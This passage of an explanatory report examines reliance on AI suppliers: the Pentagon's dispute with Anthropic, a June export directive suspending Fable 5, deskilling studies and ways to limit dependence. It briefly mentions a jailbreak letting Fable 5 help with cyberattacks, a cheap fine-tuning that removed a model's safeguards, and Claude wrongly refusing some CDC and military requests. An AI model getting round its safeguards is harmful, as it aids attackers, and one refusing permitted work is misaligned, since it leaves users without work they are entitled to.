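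Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", because any supplier might have fallen behind its rivals. Lockheed Martin, the largest American military contractor, said it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single vendor for any of its work. Trade associations for other contractors told the California court of canceled contracts, frozen partnerships and products that companies had to re-engineer because they included Claude.

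### The software or people's habits

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The work was in disconnecting each integration separately and getting security approval for a replacement before it could be used on a classified system. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

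People also had to change how they worked. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which requests it handles badly and which answers need checking. Kahn worried that after the switch, staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected the heaviest users, who had built the most customized workflows, to struggle most.

The evidence on habits is mostly anecdotal, and some of it points the other way. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he had led the break with Anthropic and so had reason to praise the replacements. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it gets as much done as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which offers no API access and no way to build agents. Claude would have been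 just as limited on that portal, so the remark is not evidence that the replacements are worse.

The timing suggests that software and approvals caused most of the delay. A new supplier was ready within hours and Maven switched within months, but the remaining systems took until the fall. Since staff mostly used Claude to summarize and sort information, switching was probably easier for the Pentagon than it would be for a software company whose agents run all day.

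### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Neither lawsuit could have made the Pentagon keep Claude. The California court blocked the government's measures on March 26 but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law at issue there concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The court doubted that officials believed Anthropic was an adversary. They had just threatened to declare the company essential to national defense, and on the morning of March 4 Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close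 here." By the time of the ruling, the government had given up its central technical argument, that Anthropic had a back door into the installed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges under the other law, reached the opposite result on September 25 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He saw no retaliation because, in his view, the Pentagon had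 excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference, but the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. They disagreed less about the technology. Anthropic cannot access an installed model, as the California court found, but it does decide during training what the model will refuse, as the D.C. Circuit stressed. A buyer can test for such refusals before installing a model, as the Pentagon did with each model, but the buyer cannot be sure of finding them all.

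On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling threatens all defense contractors (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

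### The export directive of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only days before, while Mythos 5 was a more specialized model with restricted access. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that its other models stayed available.

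Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), news reports said that an American company had taken the matter to senior officials. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The letter gave no details of the security concern and the government published no criteria, so outsiders could not judge how serious the jailbreak was. The concern was reasonable, since Anthropic had reported that an earlier Mythos model found critical flaws in every major operating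 system and browser.

The directive also went beyond earlier interpretations of export law. Washington had restricted chip exports for years, and in January 2025 it briefly adopted a rule on model weights. But in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or its source code, is not an export. The June letter treated API access as an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

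On June 26, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored that model to a group of American organizations that run and protect critical infrastructure. After a 19-day absence, Fable 5 returned to customers abroad on July 1 with tighter safeguards, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

### Customers abroad

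Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some companies had built the withdrawn models into their operations and had to stop mid-task. Their continuity plans covered provider failures, but here the provider was working normally and the law forbade it to serve them. American customers lost the models too, but only American organizations regained Mythos 5 in June. For five days, they had one of Anthropic's two best models while foreign customers had neither.

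The direct damage was probably small, because Fable 5 was so new that most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. The political reaction was stronger. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of the people using their AI tools.

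Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, although allied with Washington, paid for its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same duplication in frontier AI, because no promise of access is fully credible. The comparison explains the French president's reaction better than it predicts what Europe will do, because a navigation system can remain useful for many years once it is in orbit, while a frontier model falls behind within months.

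They also cite an analysis by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, whose title warned that ad hoc American controls "could help China". Foreign customers who doubt American models may turn to Chinese open-weight ones, though Beijing could withhold future versions.

### How a cutoff of AI differs from a halt in goods

| | Chinese magnets, 2025 | Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Fable 5, 2026 |
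| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acted | The supplier's government | The buyer | The provider's government |
| Notice | None | 180 days | None |
| First effects | Factory stoppages within eight weeks | Civilian agencies lost access the same day | The same evening |
| Alternatives | Very few | OpenAI, Google, xAI | Older Claude models and several rivals |
| Outcome | Faster licensing after about ten weeks, but licenses still required | Replaced in seven months | Restored after 19 days |

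An API customer has no stock to draw on, because the provider produces each answer on request. A carmaker with six weeks of magnets in its warehouse could have continued normal production through a 19-day interruption, but a company that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it on the first evening.

The Pentagon's installed copies of Claude served as something like a stockpile. They kept working after the break with Anthropic, so the Pentagon could spend seven months moving to other suppliers during a war. Civilian agencies that used Claude through a website or an API lost access as soon as an administrator blocked it.

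Alternatives are much easier to find for AI models than for magnets. Carmakers had almost nowhere else to order magnets in 2025, but a Fable 5 customer could send its requests to another model the same night and accept somewhat worse answers. Testing a permanent replacement takes longer, and many customers who began on June 13 would still have been testing when Fable 5 came back.

Access can also return as quickly as it disappears. When Anthropic switched Fable 5 back on, customers did not have to wait for a factory to restart or a ship to arrive. A brief interruption therefore does little harm to the government that orders it, so officials may be more willing to cut off a model over a problem like a jailbreak than to stop shipments of a physical product.

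### Who used the leverage

With offshoring, the danger comes from a foreign supplier and its government. In both 2026 cases, the American government acted against an American company, so buying from a domestic provider made American buyers no safer.

In June, the Commerce Department wanted to keep a capability away from foreigners, and cutting off allied customers was a side effect. It did not ask any foreign government for a concession, whereas China traded its magnet licenses for changes in American policy. The June directive is therefore better evidence that Washington can cut off foreign customers than that it wants to use that power to bargain.

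Hegseth did try to use leverage as a buyer. His ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic threatened far more of the company's business than the military contract did. Anthropic told the court it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but it did not give in. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the order. The Pentagon could carry out the threat because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to replace Anthropic.

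### When a provider refuses a customer

Providers sometimes cut customers off without a government order. The largest known example is OpenAI's decision to block API access from China in 2024, though it matched American policy. Other cutoffs were commercial. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a programming-tool company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said he had received less than five days' notice. The company bought some capacity from other hosts and encouraged its users to try Google's Gemini. That August Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build a competing service.

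Providers have also refused service on ethical grounds. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper later reported that the unit had moved the data within days and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

A model can also refuse a customer's requests by mistake. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude would not answer some of its questions. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, whose safeguards were not set up for its work. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the system once they learned of the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

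## Does relying on AI make people lose skills?

A company that loses access to a model can fall back on its own staff if they still know how to do the work. Reliance on AI could leave it without such staff in three ways. Experienced staff could get worse at a skill they no longer practice, beginners could fail to learn it, and firms could stop hiring beginners. The evidence is strongest for beginners, because researchers have run randomized experiments on them.

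### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The clinics used the software only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors who had grown used to it performed without it.

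In the three months before the doctors began using the AI software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such help become less focused and less motivated when they have to decide alone.

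However, more than the software changed between the two periods being compared. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but busier doctors or a different mix of patients could still explain some of the fall. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. Either the doctors lost more skill than the software made up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research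 on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill.

A newer Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had the software, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after losing it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no different from the first. The rate for experienced doctors stayed between 27 and 28 percent throughout.

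Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and he and his Norwegian colleagues suggest a way to reconcile them. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the Polish result is real, it may reflect a lapse of attention that ends once doctors stop using AI for good, which would be much less serious than losing the skill. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss of skill. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and improvement from that practice could have hidden some decline.

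Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than office workers have used AI. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, although they seldom practiced it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. This is a bad sign for office work, because most of what people hand to AI there is thinking.

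### Beginners who learn with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works and how to read and find errors in code that uses it.

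The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned this skill by getting stuck and solving the problems themselves.

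They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
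| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33 percent. The whole loss therefore came from people who let the assistant do the thinking. This does not prove that better habits would have prevented the loss, because Shen and Tamkin did not assign the habits, and stronger programmers may ask better questions. The experiment also tested people minutes after their first hour with a new tool, and the assistant used a model from 2024. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells a leading programming assistant, published the result against its commercial interest.

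*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. It took place in about fifty classrooms in the fall of 2023, over four 90-minute math sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practiced with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, another with a version that teachers had helped design, which gave hints and withheld the answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes.

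Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students who had textbooks but no AI, and those with the hint-giving tutor did 127 percent better. On a later test without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the students who had practiced without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that the tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, so doing better in practice did not mean they had learned more. An employer who looks only at what junior staff produce with AI could overestimate how much they have learned, as could a teacher who looked only at the practice problems.

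Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, later ran an experiment with 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey. He told FutureEd that the teachers seemed to use AI to replace their own preparation, with very little back-and-forth, and that the resulting materials were not good enough.

Newer trials show better results, mostly when the AI was designed to teach or students used it that way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. Those with AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterward, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading.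 That probably explains why the average result was better than in Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment, since reading is a good way to learn facts but people learn to program mainly by programming.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found gains. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors in five British secondary schools supervised a model Google had adapted for teaching and approved the great majority of its messages without changes. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) summarizes a 2025 trial in which an AI tutor outperformed a well-taught university physics class.

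Outside a trial, students don't have to use the tutor. The same summary cites a survey of American science and engineering students in which 54 percent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 percent used it as a shortcut to answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which draws on records from a commercial mathematics platform, finds that students now spend less time on problems and learn less from them. Four of its authors work for the platform's owner, the publisher McGraw Hill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer users practice differently from earlier ones, in a way that resembles practice with AI, but its tests could not show that AI was the cause.

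### Firms that hire fewer beginners

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do and followed employment in each age group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap, and overall employment has kept growing. The declines came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many left, and were concentrated in occupations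 where people use AI to do tasks for them.

This fits Stetskov's account well, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, part of it appeared before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

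Findings from France and Canada differ. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no visible fall in total jobs. This closely resembles the American pattern. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Canadian employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak market for young workers in general. Such a weak market is less likely to explain the American result, because that study compares young people with other young people. The evidence so far makes an effect of AI on junior hiring likely in the United States and France, but its size is uncertain.

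It is too early to know how this affects the supply of experienced staff. Stetskov estimates that a programmer needs five to eight years to become senior, so a shortage of seniors caused by firms not hiring beginners in 2023 would appear between 2028 and 2031. A shortfall of a fifth is also much less severe than the closure of a production line, because most of the young people who would have entered these jobs still do, and they can train others.

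AI may reduce the training some workers get. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, says that AI speeds up senior engineers but can harm juniors, who learn by working beside them. He had earlier seen trainees lose practice in hospitals. A surgeon needs a trainee's hands in an open operation but can control a surgical robot alone, so trainees in robotic operations mostly watched.

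Some managers are more optimistic about beginners. In February 2026 the consulting firm Thoughtworks published conclusions from a private meeting on the future of software engineering, including that "juniors are more profitable than they have ever been" because AI shortens the period when new hires cost more than they produce (quoted in Willison 2026). The participants worried more about mid-level engineers who joined during the hiring boom of the previous decade and may never have learned the fundamentals. If they are right, some of the weakness in skills that people blame on AI predates AI.

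### Are software engineers losing their skills?

Stetskov supports his argument about programmers with a 2025 trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI.

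The trial measured speed, so even taken at face value it could not show that anyone had lost a skill. METR (2025) also thought "AI slows down developers" was the wrong lesson and suspected it might not be true. It was more confident that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

METR (2026) reports on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, although the plausible range ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less. METR thinks the real gain was larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to stay out of the experiment. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

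METR treats these refusals to work without AI as a flaw in its data, but they are also evidence of dependence. One developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and most still did the work by hand when METR asked, but they had lost patience with it. If a company's AI provider disappeared, the company would immediately have slower work and unhappy staff. Getting used to working by hand again should take far less time than learning to program.

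AI agents have improved a great deal since both trials. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, during the first trial. On METR's coding tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. This weakens the part of Stetskov's argument that assumes companies will still need as many senior engineers in ten years.

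His own experience supports a different part of it. In September 2026 Stetskov described shipping 17 sets of code changes without writing any of the code. The AI's code needed 32 corrections and included a security flaw of a kind that can let one user open another user's records. He was able to catch the flaw before release because he had spent years writing software by hand. Shen and Tamkin's results make it doubtful that someone who had learned with AI from the start would have spotted it.

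No study has yet shown that using AI makes experienced programmers worse at their work. There is much stronger evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the work for them, and Stetskov's forecast depends on beginners.

### Why forgetting assembly language did little harm

The strongest counterargument is that programmers have given up a basic skill before. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, spelling out each small step for the processor. From the late 1950s, programs called compilers took over this work by translating more readable languages into the processor's instructions. Software did not collapse, even though most programmers today have never written assembly language.

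Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, argues that programmers who never learn an older skill learn something else instead. In an interview on his blog, apenwarr (*Web Summit Vancouver 2026*), he says he learned assembly language as a boy because he could not afford the extra hundred dollars for a compiler, and has written almost none since. Knowing it still gives him an advantage, he says, but people who never learned it write software that he can't. *The Factory Model* (Osmani, 2026) likewise describes AI agents as another rise in the level of abstraction at which programmers work, and argues that the core of software engineering has not changed.

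The precedent is a good one, but compilers had three advantages that AI models only partly share.

Compilers are reliable but not perfect. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported more than 325 previously unknown errors in C compilers. But a programming language has fixed rules, so a compiler's output is either right or wrong, and most programmers can work for years without encountering a compiler error that matters. A request in English can have several meanings, and an AI model may pick the wrong one without mentioning the others. Agents become more reliable by testing their own code, which works well if somebody has written down what the program should do.

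Compilers are also always available. The most widely used ones are free and run on the programmer's own machine, where no company or government can withdraw them. Open-weight models come close to this, but customers who use a frontier model through an API can suddenly lose access, as happened with Fable 5.

Finally, a few specialists can check compilers on behalf of everyone. They still use assembly language to build compilers and to make video software and AI models run faster. Pennarun says the people who tune AI models this way are very well paid because so few know how. Everyone uses the same compilers, so when one specialist corrects an error, every user benefits. AI writes a different program for each customer, so each program needs its own check. A second model can do some of the checking, but it may make the same mistake as the first, and then a person has to catch it.

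The reply therefore works best for tasks that an open-weight model can do and whose results people can check with a test, such as converting records from one format to another. It is weak for a task like judging whether a contract clause is enforceable, where a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing AI with pocket calculators. Schools chose to teach arithmetic by hand first and allow calculators later, when students could recognize an absurd answer. Brookings expects AI to be harder to handle because it can be confidently wrong, it decides how to frame a problem as well as solving it, and skipping an essay saves a student far more work than skipping a sum. Pennarun answers that he has not done long division on paper since grade school and his mind is no worse for it. He worries more about people who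 supervise a machine that is nearly always right, like the driver of a car that almost drives itself, because their attention wanders just before the rare mistake. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar happened to the Polish doctors, and hiring more experienced people would not prevent it.

### A supplier that can teach

An AI provider's customers can use the same model to do a task or to learn how to do it themselves, usually at the same price. Pennarun says that anyone who wants to learn assembly language today can ask Claude to teach it and set quizzes, and learn much faster than he did. Offshoring had no real counterpart to this. A Taiwanese contractor that assembled notebook computers had no reason to teach its American customers how to assemble them again. TSMC did pass on its skill in Arizona, but it had to build a plant and send its own people.

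AI can also help a firm recover know-how that its staff have lost. In 2025 Morgan Stanley told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had built a tool on OpenAI's models that describes the bank's old code in plain English, so that programmers can rewrite it in a modern language. The bank said the tool had been through nine million lines and saved 280,000 hours of work. Companies were already keeping old programs running decades before AI because the people who understood them had retired.

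This works because the code records what the program does. A model cannot recover what no one recorded, such as the impurity that Fogbank needed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds a similar division in the job market. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, but has grown among experienced workers in occupations that depend on practice. Firms could make some of the knowledge gained through practice available to models by recording how their experts correct them, as Nadella recommends, though these records are still a poor substitute for an expert who can explain the corrections.

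If an AI provider cut off a firm that planned to retrain its staff with the provider's model, the firm would lose both the model's work and its means of retraining. An open-weight model avoids this, and being some months behind the frontier matters little for teaching. Models from several years ago could already teach the Python and accounting rules a beginner needs. Practice takes longer, because beginners still have to write the code or work through the accounts themselves before they can tell when the model is wrong.

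## What can buyers and governments do to limit the dependence?

Buyers worried about a physical supply usually keep a stock, qualify a second supplier, preserve some production at home, keep skilled people in practice or sign a supply agreement. Each of these has a counterpart for AI, and Woodward and Rogoyski combine most of them in a layered strategy for countries without a frontier developer. Such a country would negotiate guarantees of access, control the computers that run its most important AI, and keep open-weight models in reserve. It would also share large machines with its neighbors, train people and keep paying for ordinary cybersecurity. They think that for a country with little money, a pound spent on the basic security of essential services almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model.

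### Stored models

A factory uses up its stock of magnets as it builds cars, but a company can run a stored model any number of times if it has the hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors to serve Kimi K3, although ten would be enough to hold its weights. At an assumed $40,000 each, 64 processors cost about $2.6 million, not counting the building, power and staff. Magnets cost almost nothing to store, but idle processors lose value every month, so a company does better to use them for routine work and suspend that work in an emergency.

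Woodward and Rogoyski want buyers to hold the weights themselves. Renting an open-weight model from a host is cheaper, but a government can shut down a host as easily as an API. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a start-up association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and companies to argue for continued access. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta joined a statement in favor of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. The association accepted tougher rules for services operated by companies in rival countries, but not for foreign weights that an American company runs on its own machines. Lawmakers may not respect this distinction, so buyers have good reason to download a model before they need it.

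In much of the world, hardware is the main obstacle to running AI independently. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted a public cloud region, and 30 of those offered the processors that AI uses. Elsewhere, a small open-weight model on an ordinary server may be the only AI that a government can run itself. But anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Closed models can also lose their safeguards. In one experiment, training an OpenAI model on ten examples through the company's own API undid its safeguards and cost less than 20 cents.

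### Second sources

In February 2026 the Pentagon had ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, but the first three ran only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' products on its classified networks. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department promises an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". The eight companies are not all substitutes for one another, because some, such as Amazon and Oracle, mainly supply the cloud that other companies' models run on.

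Even after signing these agreements, the Pentagon needed about five more months to finish replacing Claude. A contract lets a buyer switch, but the alternative becomes a second source only when it has passed security approval and handles real work. The buyer then has to maintain two sets of prompts and run two rounds of tests whenever a provider retires a model. Most firms that use several models avoid this extra work, since they still send over 90 percent of their requests to one model.

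In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave the military and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the best models from several companies. He also told them to ensure that no company could disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. These aims could conflict, because if officials treat a supplier's limits on use, like Anthropic's, as a way of disabling a system, they will have fewer suppliers to choose from.

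A week after signing the memorandum, the same administration cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. Those who used Fable 5 through large cloud platforms lost access too, because the order applied to Anthropic and the model disappeared from every platform at once. A buyer who gets one model through two clouds therefore still has only one supplier. Models from two American companies protect a foreign buyer from a decision by one company, but not from a government order that covers both. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight model that the buyer can run itself. Few European hospitals could send patient records to a service in China, so for them the open-weight model matters more than a supplier under a second government.

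### Contracts and portability rules

The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) has applied to new federal AI contracts since September 30, 2025. Agencies must negotiate protections against lock-in, such as the right to move their data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and clear prices. They must test products on data the vendor has not seen, before buying where possible. Contracts must also bar vendors from training their commercial models on an agency's private data without its consent, which addresses the leak of know-how that worries Nadella.

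The rules have two large gaps. They do not apply to national security systems, so they would not have covered the military's use of Claude on classified networks. They also exempt common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors, even though AI built into an office suite is among the hardest kinds to stop using.

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives cloud customers in general the right to leave their provider. The provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The right covers the customer's data, but the provider can withhold material that would expose its trade secrets. A bank could take its records, but probably not the weights of a closed model it had tuned on the provider's system.

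Private buyers can ask for similar terms. Morgan Lewis' *Digital Dependency and Key Considerations in Outsourcing Deals* suggests clauses on exit assistance, transition deadlines and source code escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it if the vendor fails. A maker of ordinary business software may agree to escrow, but a frontier AI developer is unlikely to deposit its most valuable asset for one customer. No contract can require a provider to defy its own government, so these clauses help most in commercial disputes.

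### Domestic capacity

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that training frontier models is out of reach for almost every country except the United States and China. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws as much power as a small city. A country that tried would also need researchers whom the leading laboratories are trying to hire, and it would have to spend again for the next model.

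Matching an older model is much cheaper. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Over three years that is a reduction by a factor of about 23, so a model that cost $60 million to train in 2023 would cost under $3 million in 2026 from this effect alone. A determined country can build last year's model, which may be enough for most government work but not for defense against attackers who have this year's.

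The cheaper option is to control where and how models run. Woodward and Rogoyski give these costs as rough orders of magnitude:

| What the country controls | Cost | Risk it reduces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government or company withdraws a model |
| Its own data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal work | Foreigners see sensitive data |
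| Open-weight models tuned to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local users |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials cannot judge or use what they buy |

Britain is funding most of the measures on this list. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and its Sovereign AI Unit has a £500 million program to back British firms. A separate £1.1 billion hardware plan includes £750 million for a national supercomputer, due in 2030. A group of British companies is training an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while one cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Despite this spending, British users lost access to Fable 5 in June.

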